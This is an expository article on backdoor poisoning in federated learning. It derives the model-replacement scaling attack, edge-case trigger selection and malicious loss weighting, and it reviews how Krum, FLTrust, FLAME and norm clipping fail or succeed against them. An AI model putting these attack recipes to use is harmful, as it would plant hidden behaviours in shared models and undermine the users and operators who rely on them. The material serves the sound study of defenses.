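# Backdoor attacks in federated learning and how loss design affects their strength

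## How federated training works and how a client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results from all the clients it hears from. Google researchers set out the original algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They proposed the method for data such as typed text and personal photos, which are useful for training but often too private to collect.

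Nobody inspects a client's data or watches it train, so an attacker who controls a client can train its copy of the model to include a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. What a model learns depends heavily on its loss function, a formula that measures how wrong each prediction is. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. An attacker can change the loss function to strengthen a backdoor, and a defender can change it to weaken one. The effect of the loss function itself is hard to isolate, because an attacker who can change it can usually change several other things too.

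### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging (FedAvg), which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely used way to combine client models. It runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a shared model with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. After one or more passes over its data it returns its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

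$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The sum includes only the selected clients. Early versions of *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* mistakenly summed over all clients, but the later text corrects this. It is often easier to think in terms of the update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the change a client makes to the model it received. The new shared model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates.

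Work on backdoors often gives every client the same weight instead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed* that a client reports its own $n_k$, so a malicious client could exaggerate it to gain influence. With ten selected clients and equal weights, one malicious update enters the shared model at a tenth of its size. Some experiments shrink it further. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, multiply the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate set by the server and $n$ counts all participants, not just the selected ones. In their image experiments, $\eta$ was 1 and $n$ was 100, so each update entered at a hundredth of its size. Two papers can therefore both report results "under FedAvg" even though one scales down malicious updates ten times as much as the other.

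Most of the training happens on the clients, where the server can't observe it. In the handwritten-digit experiments of McMahan and colleagues, a client held 600 images. With batches of ten and five passes over the data, it took 300 training steps before sending the server an update, and its loss function affected every step.

Data also differ from client to client, a condition known as non-IID data. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting the digits so that most clients held only two of the ten. With one local pass per round in batches of ten, their convolutional network needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 34 when the clients held similar mixtures. Honest clients with such different data send back very different updates, so a server cannot treat an odd-looking update as proof of an attack.

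### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

Backdooring is one of several kinds of poisoning. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse overall or stop training from converging, and the drop in accuracy reveals it. Plain label flipping is narrower. If an attacker relabels its images of dogs as cats, the shared model starts to misclassify ordinary dogs, which anyone who checks accuracy for each class can notice. A backdoored model still classifies ordinary dogs correctly and labels a dog as a cat only when the trigger is present. "Cat" is then the target label.

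An artificial trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the input. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a white square in the corner of an image. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. Any unedited photo of a green car can activate such a backdoor. Their definition also covers a special hat or pair of glasses, because the attacker then changes the scene and not the image file. Semantic backdoors resemble label flipping in that the training images are unaltered and only their labels are wrong, but the model must still classify all other cars as cars.

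Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the shared model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. Including those inputs can inflate the score. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel-pattern trigger, ordinary data poisoning left "backdoor accuracy" at 10%, the same as a model with no backdoor, because a tenth of the test images really are birds, the target class. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) removes such images first, so its method would put the same result near zero.

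The attack success rate (ASR) for semantic triggers can also be measured on very few distinct images. CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photos in this field, contains only 30 green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three images for each semantic trigger and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so the test inputs had little variety.

### What a malicious client can change

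In the simplest attack, relabelling, the client adds the trigger to some of its examples (or picks out examples that already have it), gives them the target label, and trains as usual. This is data poisoning, and it needs no access to the training software. A stronger attacker changes the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the loss. It can also alter the trained parameters before sending them. Model replacement, for example, scales up the update so that it survives averaging.

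*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) classifies attackers by how much of a client's training they control. A "black-box" attacker can only replace local data, a "white-box" attacker can also adjust the local training settings, and a "full-box" attacker can replace the training procedure. Dao and colleagues use a coarser split that counts everything beyond the data as model poisoning. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it groups together a new loss, a longer training run and a hundredfold multiplication of the update. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot show which one made the backdoor stronger.

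### Cross-entropy and the pull of a single example

Nearly all of these attacks start from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The model produces a score $z_j$, called a logit, for each class $j$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If $y$ is the training label and $p$ is the probability the model gives to it, cross-entropy is

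$$L = -\log p = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in a logit. For the logit of the training label, the first term contributes $-1$ and the second contributes $e^{z_y}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is just $p$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p - 1$$

and its size is $1-p$. Training pushes the label's logit up with that strength, and pushes the other logits down by amounts that also add up to $1-p$.

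Suppose an attacker labels a dog image containing the trigger as "cat", and the shared model, which has no backdoor yet, gives "cat" a probability of $p = 0.01$. The cross-entropy gradient on the "cat" logit then has magnitude $1-p = 0.99$, close to the maximum of 1. This is about twenty times the magnitude for an ordinary example that the model already fits at 0.95, which is 0.05. The effect on the model's parameters also depends on how they feed into the logits, but $1-p$ is the part that comes from the loss. Cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, which early in an attack are the poisoned ones. An outlier-suppressing loss, which gives badly fitted examples less influence, would reduce the gradient from these poisoned examples.

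The poisoned example's pull also weakens as the client's own copy learns the backdoor, and it almost vanishes once that copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. But the server then averages the copy with honest ones, which may remove most of the backdoor. Ordinary cross-entropy measures how well the local copy has learned the backdoor, not how much of it will remain in the shared model.

### The two-part objective

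A malicious client needs its model to do two jobs, so its basic objective has two terms:

$$L_{\text{mal}} = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average cross-entropy on correctly labelled examples, $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the average on triggered examples with the target label, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the backdoor weight. Fenaux and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both write the objective as a plain sum over the two sets of examples, so the balance depends on the sizes of the sets. *Color Matters* (2026), a study of trigger colour, still uses this two-part loss as a baseline in one of its two settings, where malicious clients train only on clean and triggered cross-entropy.

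Relabelling sets a value of $\lambda$ even if the attacker doesn't change the loss. If 20 of the 64 examples in a batch are poisoned and the loss is the batch average, the backdoor term has a weight of 20/64, or about 0.31. Xie and colleagues used that ratio for handwritten digits and 5 in 64, about 0.08, for CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore raise the backdoor weight by poisoning more data. This is not identical to raising the weight in the loss directly, since more poisoned examples may also add variety and leave less room for clean ones. Still, if a paper credits its results to a heavier backdoor term, the natural comparison is an attack that only relabels more examples.

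When the backdoor weight $\lambda$ is zero, the client trains honestly. As $\lambda$ increases, the backdoor term makes up more of each step, so ASR should rise, and at some point the clean term becomes too weak to protect main-task accuracy. The two terms conflict because they train the model to give different outputs on triggered inputs. If the trigger is distinctive, though, the model can learn to tell triggered inputs from clean ones, and ASR and main-task accuracy may both stay high over a wide range of weights.

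The clearest evidence on balancing the loss terms comes from non-federated training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a model to read two-digit numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. They compared fixed, equal weights with weights recomputed during training to make the combined gradient as small as possible.

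| Training | Main task | Multiply trigger | Add trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Equal fixed weights | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Recomputed weights | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

There is a small trade-off here, with better weights adding 1.4 to 2 points on each task. The table has only one fixed setting, so a little hand-tuning might have narrowed the gap. The experiment had no defence and no honest clients to dilute the result.

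In a federated setting, Xie and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples per batch from 1 to all 64 and found that the attack success rate (ASR) first rose and then fell. With fully poisoned batches of handwritten digits, the shared model predicted the target label for every input. ASR was 100% and main-task accuracy about 10%, so the attack had wrecked the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it. The malicious clients had also multiplied their updates by 100, so the damage reflects this scaling as well as the proportion of poisoned examples. The test included no robust defence.

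In between, main-task accuracy can change little. *Act in Collusion* (2024), which studies several attackers with different targets, reports accuracy between 72.8% and 74.3% on CIFAR-10 across five levels of poisoning, with no steady decline. On a set of traffic-sign images, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 96.8%. ASR mostly rose, with some sharp reversals. But the experiment raised the share of poisoned examples together with a second attack setting, so it does not isolate the effect of $\lambda$.

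### Three places where a loss can act

The malicious client is the obvious place to change a loss because the attacker controls everything on it. The attacker also sees the shared model each time the server selects that client, but does not control the honest clients or the server's rule for combining updates. Papers differ in what else they assume the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues assume it knows nothing about the other clients or the server's rule. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, allow an attacker that adapts to the general design of the defence but cannot see the current honest updates or the server's thresholds. Fenaux and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker sees the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. Withstanding this last attacker is much stronger evidence that a defence works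 than withstanding the first.

Whoever runs the system can also prescribe a different loss for clients to train with. Each honest client has access only to the shared model and its own data, while the poisoned examples are on malicious clients, where a full-box attacker will ignore the prescribed loss. An outlier-suppressing loss on honest clients would therefore never be applied to a poisoned example, although it could still change how strongly honest training pulls the shared model back towards normal behaviour. A black-box attacker instead feeds bad data into unmodified software, so the prescribed loss acts on the poisoned examples directly.

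The third place is the server's rule for combining updates. The weighted average minimises a loss, the weighted sum of *squared* distances to the clients' models, so a single extreme model can pull it a long way. If the server minimises unsquared distances instead, it gets the geometric median, which limits that pull. This is a form of robust aggregation, the general name for rules that limit or discard unusual updates. It can still fail. Xie and colleagues got a backdoor past an approximate geometric median by splitting the trigger among several malicious clients.

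The server never sees the raw data, so a loss computed there measures updates rather than examples. Fenaux and colleagues give the server a small clean dataset for repairing the model afterwards, whereas Dao and colleagues rule this out on privacy grounds. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, the server cannot inspect individual updates either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that median-based rules are incompatible with this protocol.

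## Relabelled data alone: the 2019 EMNIST study and later baselines

Relabelling is a strong attack when one organisation trains a model on a single pool of data. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, cite earlier work in which about 50 poisoned examples made a deep network misclassify chosen inputs with high confidence. A theorem by Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, helps to explain why so few can be enough. They consider a two-class problem in which the model has spare features that are always zero on ordinary data, and the trigger switches one of them on without disturbing the features already in use. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest errors on its training set. For the backdoor to work on a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs, with probability at least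 $1-\delta$, it is enough for the number of poisoned examples to be of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ measures how flexible the family of models is. The amount of clean data does not appear in this expression. Thanks to the spare feature, some classifier fits the clean and the poisoned examples without a single error, and the learner finds it however small the poisoned share is.

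A server running FedAvg averages a few models that clients have each trained for a short time. Most of those clients hold no poisoned examples, so the share of malicious clients matters a great deal. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 400 malicious participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy with poisoned data alone, but only 8 with model replacement, which scales up the malicious update.

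### Three causes of weakness

The first cause is that averaging dilutes the malicious update, so a backdoor that works perfectly in the client's own copy of the model may have little effect in the shared model.

Honest clients can also weaken the backdoor by training on similar inputs with the correct label. If the attacker labels green cars as birds, an honest client with a photo of a green car trains on it as a car, which lowers the "bird" logit. A patch trigger largely avoids this, because honest clients have no pictures with the patch. But if the attacker labels patched dogs as cats, honest training on ordinary dogs still lowers the "cat" logit for dogs, and some of that effect can carry over to patched dogs.

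A malicious client's updates get smaller as it fits its own poisoned examples, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the target label. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the last-layer gradient for the target label's weights as $1-p$ times the example's feature vector.

A two-class calculation shows how sharply the push falls off. Let $z$ be the target logit minus the other logit, and suppose training acts directly on $z$. Then $z$ grows at the rate $1-p = 1/(1+e^z)$, and the training needed to move it from $z_0$ to $z_1$ is

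$$(z_1 + e^{z_1}) - (z_0 + e^{z_0})$$

Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9 takes about 16 units of training, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 92. The exact figures don't transfer to real training, which changes parameters rather than logits, but extra passes over poisoned examples the model already fits well will still add little to the update. This follows from the formula, and the experiments below do not measure how much it weakens the attack.

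An invented example shows how dilution and contradiction combine. Ten equal clients take part in a round, and each changes the target logit on a triggered input. The one malicious client raises it by 2, and the nine honest clients lower it by 0.1 each. For small updates, averaging the parameters changes the logit by roughly the average of these amounts:

$$\frac{2 - 9 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.11$$

Dilution alone would have left a gain of 0.2, but contradiction removes nearly half of that, leaving just over 0.1. If all ten clients in the next round are honest, the logit falls by 0.1, so about one round without an attacker erases the gain.

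At 0.11 per round, a malicious client that takes part in every round needs about 42 rounds to raise $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 in the two-class case. If it takes part in only one round in ten, the nine honest rounds wipe out each gain and the backdoor never builds up. With these numbers, malicious clients must make up more than 1/21 of the selected clients on average, or about 4.8%, for the backdoor to grow. If the honest clients had no effect on the target logit, there would be no such threshold, because each attack would add a lasting 0.2 and even rare attacks would add up. In practice, a malicious client pushes less once the shared model has partly learned the backdoor, so ASR may level off well short of 100%.

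Bhagoji and colleagues tested relabelling directly on a task of classifying images of clothing. One of the ten clients was malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The malicious client added copies of one image to its data, labelled with the wrong class the attacker wanted. Even 1,000 copies were "completely ineffective", with or without a little random noise. Bhagoji and colleagues attributed this to the averaging, which scales down the malicious update. However, the honest clients' correctly labelled images of clothing may also have contributed by contradicting the false label.

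The result was different when the server took the median of each parameter across clients, which doesn't divide the malicious update by ten. An unscaled malicious update then made the shared model misclassify the chosen image with confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. This supports the dilution explanation, although the malicious client in this test trained directly towards the wrong answer instead of mixing relabelled copies into ordinary data.

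### The 2019 EMNIST study

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, let honest clients hold correctly labelled versions of the examples the attacker was targeting, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Bhagoji and colleagues had not allowed. The malicious clients also multiplied their updates by about 30 to cancel the averaging, so the study does not test relabelling alone. It still gives useful evidence on what share of clients must be attackers for a backdoor to work, and on what happens when the server removes the scaling.

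The data came from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each client held about 100 images from one of 3,383 writers, so real differences in handwriting made the data non-IID. The server picked 30 clients per round, and each made five passes over its data in batches of 20. The model was a small convolutional network.

Sun and colleagues chose several "target clients" and tried to make the shared model read those people's 7s as 1s, without adding a patch to the images. Other people's 7s could still be read correctly. Each target client counted as a separate backdoor task because the clients' handwriting differed. The main experiments used 30 tasks, or around 300 images. This backdoor is hard to maintain because the model must misread some 7s while honest clients keep training it to recognise 7s in general.

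Sun and colleagues compared two patterns of attack. In the random pattern, a fixed share $\epsilon$ of all clients was malicious and the server drew its 30 clients by chance, so a round could contain no attackers or several. In the fixed-frequency pattern, exactly one malicious client appeared every $f$ rounds, with

$$f = \frac{1}{30\,\epsilon}$$

so that both patterns gave the same number of attackers on average. A malicious share of 3.3%, about 112 clients, corresponds to one attacker in every round. A share of 0.33%, about 11 clients, corresponds to one attacker every ten rounds. At 3.3%, random selection leaves roughly 36% of rounds with no attacker at all, which gives honest clients time to repair the model. The fixed-frequency attack was slightly more effective, and Sun and colleagues used it for most of their analysis.

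Sun and colleagues plot success over the training rounds and give no table of final rates. Without a defence, success depended largely on the share of malicious clients and dropped when that share was below 1%. Reaching 1% would be difficult in a large service. They note that a realistic mobile system might have ten million clients, so an attacker would need to compromise 100,000 phones.

The defences were simple. Norm clipping limits the length, or norm, of each update. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a limit $M$, the server shrinks it to length $M$:

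$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert/M)}$$

Sun and colleagues tried limits of 10, 5 and 3 on the norm of each update, with one attacker in every round. The attacker knew the limit and trained a backdoored model that stayed within it. A limit of 3 countered the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not counter it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2.

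The study's closest test of relabelling without scaling is the clipping limit of 3. A malicious update of that length is not much bigger than a large honest one, and averaging over 30 clients reduces its contribution to a length of about 0.1. Clipping in effect restores the dilution that scaling was meant to cancel. Even an attacker who took part in every round could not overcome this dilution, at least when honest clients' data contradicted the backdoor.

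Adding a little random noise to every parameter weakened the attack further when the norm limit was 5, again without hurting main-task accuracy much. The amount of noise is unclear because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.158, more than six times as large. Norm clipping also requires a way to check updates when secure aggregation hides them from the server. Clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit, but Sun and colleagues describe doing this efficiently as an open problem.

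The 2019 EMNIST study also varied the number of backdoor tasks between 10 and 50. More tasks made the attack harder, which the study attributes to the network having more exceptions to fit and honest clients having more correctly labelled examples that counteract the backdoor. Adding tasks changes both at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from honest clients' labels contradicting the backdoor labels.

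### How much honest data contradict the attacker

Perifanis and Pavlidis give much clearer evidence on contradiction. They trained a model to recognise ten kinds of simple drawing, with ten clients that all took part in each of 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts and otherwise trained normally. This was plain label flipping, since there was no trigger. The attack's success rate is the share of ordinary circles that the model classified as donuts.

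| Malicious clients | Their weight in the average | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles called donuts | Main-task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.60% | 97.62% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.60% | 97.64% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.60% | 96.48% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.60% | 97.68% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.80% | 87.92% |

Five malicious clients with half the total weight had no effect, while three with a third of the weight did. If dilution explained the results, the larger group would have had the stronger effect. The results differ because the group of three happened to hold most of the circles, while the group of five held only about a fifth. Each row comes from a single run, but the gap between 0.60% and 12.60% is 60 of the 500 test images. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that the averaged model roughly minimises the loss over everyone's data together. It therefore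 classifies a circle as a donut only when most of the circles in training carry that label.

In the patch-trigger experiment, malicious clients added a small white pattern to 20% of their drawings and labelled them as donuts. Honest clients had no drawings with the pattern. ASR now rose steadily with the number of malicious clients, reaching 0.73% with one, 21.87% with three, 31.27% with five and 54.71% with all ten. The model labelled 0.42% of triggered drawings as donuts even without an attack, so one malicious client in ten raised ASR by only 0.31 points. Final main-task accuracy was never more than 0.8 points below its level without an attack.

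With ten malicious clients, there were no honest clients left to dilute or contradict the attack, yet ASR reached only 54.71%. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the slow growth to their training setup, in which clients could change only the model's last layer. The model therefore could not learn a new detector for the patch and had to rely on features it already computed. ASR was also still rising when training stopped. A low ASR for relabelling can thus result from the model or the length of training and have little to do with averaging.

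Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested FLTrust, a defence in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and compares each client's update with its own. It gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction and rescales all updates to the same length. This cut the patch attack's ASR to 1.76% with three malicious clients and 4.02% with five. With ten, ASR was still 50.20%, because every update the server received was poisoned. In the five-client case, FLTrust reduced the attackers' combined weight from 50.1% to 26.6%, a much smaller drop than the one in ASR. They take this to suggest that equalising the lengths also mattered.

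### Rare inputs and *Attack of the Tails*

If honest examples undo a backdoor, an attacker should do better with inputs that honest clients rarely have. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested this idea in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with what they call "edge cases", inputs whose probability under the normal data distribution is below some small threshold but not zero. An ordinary model should classify them correctly, but they seldom or never appear in its training data.

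In the black-box version of their attack, the malicious client only relabels its data. It uses the same learning rate, number of passes and other training settings as the honest clients, and it does not scale its update. They tested this version on five tasks.

| Data | Clients (per round) | Rare inputs | Wrong answer | Poisoned examples available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" | 784, from 196 photos |
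| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" | 66 |
| ImageNet photos | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan dress | A random class | 268, from 67 photos |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" | 200 |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 (100 or 10) | Sentences about Athens | A negative next word | 100 copies of a sentence |

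The main text gives 100 clients per round for Reddit, while the appendix gives 10. All five tasks started from partly trained models. The CIFAR-10 model, for example, started at 77.68% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for choosing unusual inputs. Take one layer of the network and let $A$ be the change that a backdoor makes to its weights. Suppose an ordinary input enters the layer as the vector $h'$. To leave the model's answer alone, the attacker wants $Ah' = 0$. A poisoned input enters as $h$ and needs its output shifted by some vector $v$ that leads to the wrong answer, so $Ah = v$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $A(h-h') = v$, and therefore

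$$\lVert A \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h-h' \rVert}$$

If the network represents the poisoned input almost the same way as an ordinary one, the denominator is small and the weights must change a lot. An input represented very differently can need a much smaller change. The bound covers a single layer and requires ordinary outputs to stay exactly the same. It supports choosing rare inputs, but it leaves out the averaging, so it doesn't predict how well they will work in federated training.

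Wang and colleagues tested how contradictory labels affect the attack by giving some of the rare inputs to honest clients with the correct labels. The attacker held 100%, 50% or 10% of the rare inputs, and honest clients held the rest. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still fairly strong at 50%. They conclude that honest training erases the backdoor.

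The experiment has a flaw: moving examples to honest clients also takes them from the attacker, so some of the drop could come from the attacker having less poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, going from 100% to 10% would cut the attacker's supply from 784 poisoned images to about 78. In another, more direct version of the Reddit task, honest clients' data contained the same prompt, completed with a positive word, 40,000 or 72,000 times across the 80,000 clients, and one attacker appeared every tenth round.

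Attack frequency mattered less than in the EMNIST study. Wang and colleagues varied the malicious share of clients from 0.5% to 5% and, in separate runs, had one attacker take part as often as every round or as rarely as once every hundred rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer to work, but the backdoor still gradually entered the model if training went on long enough. The same thing happens in the invented example above when honest clients' updates don't counteract the backdoor, because each small gain remains until the next attack adds to it.

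The two groups ran very similar handwriting experiments. Both used 3,383 EMNIST clients, with 30 per round and five local passes, and tried to make the model read 7s as 1s. Sun and colleagues targeted 7s that honest clients could hold with correct labels. Wang and colleagues took their 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century church records, whose handwriting is not found in EMNIST, and mixed 66 of them with 100 ordinary digits. This difference probably explains much of why the groups reached such different conclusions about small numbers of attackers, but the comparison is not controlled because the networks, starting points and attack methods also differed.

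Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor results of earlier relabelling attacks, which is that the malicious clients used too few poisoned examples. When Wang and colleagues varied the mix of clean and poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, the attack was weak both with a small share of poison and with no clean examples, although in a further test with another mixture a purely poisoned set did slightly better. The mixture clearly matters, but it cannot explain why Bhagoji and colleagues' 1,000 copies failed. A wider network was also easier to backdoor than a narrower one, which fits the role of spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's theorem.

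Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, stopped the attack that relabelled rare inputs, because training on the poisoned data produced unusually large updates. Multi-Krum, which keeps several such updates, stopped it on CIFAR-10 but not on the tweets. Norm clipping and an approximate geometric median only slowed it, since the attacker could still insert the backdoor a little at a time. In the EMNIST study, by contrast, a tight enough clipping limit worked against a backdoor that honest data contradicted.

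The defences that worked also shut out honest clients with unusual data, including clients whose examples could have contradicted the attacker's. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of those clients. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the shared model did badly on WOW planes.

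### Patch relabelling in 2026

New attacks are still usually compared with small-patch attacks, and relabelling can work well with such patches. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) compared a new attack with BadNets, the standard name for adding a patch and changing the label. The study used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server selected 10 clients per round. This gives an average of one attacker per round, although about a third of rounds would have none. Honest clients never saw the patch. The study trained ResNet-18 and VGG-19, two standard image networks, on CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing. The table gives the ASR of BadNets under six server rules.

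| Server rule | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Small network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 70.53% | 74.69% | 99.90% |
| Median of each parameter | 66.13% | 70.52% | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean | 67.50% | 69.41% | Not reported |
| FLTrust | 75.84% | 67.30% | 68.97% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.95% | 7.84% | 0.39% |
| FLAME | 7.22% | 7.78% | 0.10% |

The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Like the median, it barely affected the attack. FLAME rejects updates whose statistics differ too much from the others. On ResNet-18 it rejected 94.42% of the malicious updates but also 25.14% of the honest ones. FLTrust failed here, even though it had worked well in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments. The clients in those experiments trained only the last layer, which may make malicious updates easier to recognise, but neither paper tests this.

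These figures come from the best runs, so typical results may be lower. The paper does not state what share of the malicious clients' data was poisoned or how many rounds training lasted. Even so, 70.53% is far from the complete failure that Bhagoji and colleagues found. Main-task accuracy on ResNet-18 was 77.58%, about the same as the 77.26% without an attack.

Relabelling tends to work when there are many attackers, when they take part constantly and when honest data do little to contradict them. Foroughi and colleagues used a malicious share three times the larger of the two in the EMNIST study, and a trigger that honest clients never had. *Attack of the Tails* had far fewer attackers, but they chose inputs on which honest clients would seldom correct the model. Conditions also favoured the attackers in *Color Matters*, where two of ten clients were malicious and plain relabelling reached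 an average ASR of 84.7% to 99.9%, depending on the trigger and target.

When relabelling alone already works well, it is harder to show that a more elaborate attack is an improvement. The attack of Foroughi and colleagues alters only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. Under plain averaging, it raised ASR on ResNet-18 from 70.53% to 96.67% but lowered main-task accuracy by almost four points. On the small network, where relabelling already reached 99.90%, it scored 99.96%.

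## Scaling the update and penalising unusual ones: the model-replacement attack

A malicious client can undo the dilution that often makes relabelling weak by multiplying its update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack as model replacement, and added a training loss that penalises the malicious model for looking unusual. Theirs was the first backdoor attack on federated learning to change the client's objective as well as its data. Most of the gain over relabelling seems to come from the multiplication rather than the penalty.

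### Why a scaled update can replace the shared model

In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server scales the summed updates by $\eta/n$, its learning rate divided by the total number of participants:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

Suppose client $a$ is malicious and has trained a backdoored model $X$, starting from $w_t$. It wants the next shared model to be $X$. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

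$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k$$

The client can compute the first term but cannot see the honest updates in the second. The attack assumes that these nearly cancel, so that their sum is close to zero. The client therefore sends $\gamma(X - w_t)$, with a scaling factor of $\gamma = n/\eta$. The server's rule then produces

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k$$

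The new shared model is the attacker's model plus the step that the honest clients would have caused anyway. The backdoor therefore survives if one round of honest training is too small a step to remove it, even if the honest updates don't cancel exactly. If the server takes a plain average of $m$ equally weighted updates, the same argument gives $\gamma = m$.

Early in training, honest clients all learn the same common patterns, so their updates add up. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out. In the next-word experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, honest training soon erased backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds, while those inserted later lasted much longer. *SparseFed* (2021) gives another reason why late backdoors last, which is that most honest updates are close to zero by the end of training under the usual schedule of falling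 learning rates.

### Model replacement against data poisoning

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, 10 of them taking part in each round. The next-word prediction experiments used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The scaling factor was 100 in both.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first let one malicious client take part in a single round. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. Data poisoning alone failed to insert the backdoor. The backdoor triggered by a striped wall outlasted the one triggered by green cars, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest clients' images.

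With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, model replacement using 1% of the clients reached the same backdoor accuracy as data poisoning using 20%. For the next-word task, the comparison of 8 attackers with 400 comes from the paper's introduction. The results section gives the data-poisoning figure as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000 people, which would make the advantage of model replacement even larger.

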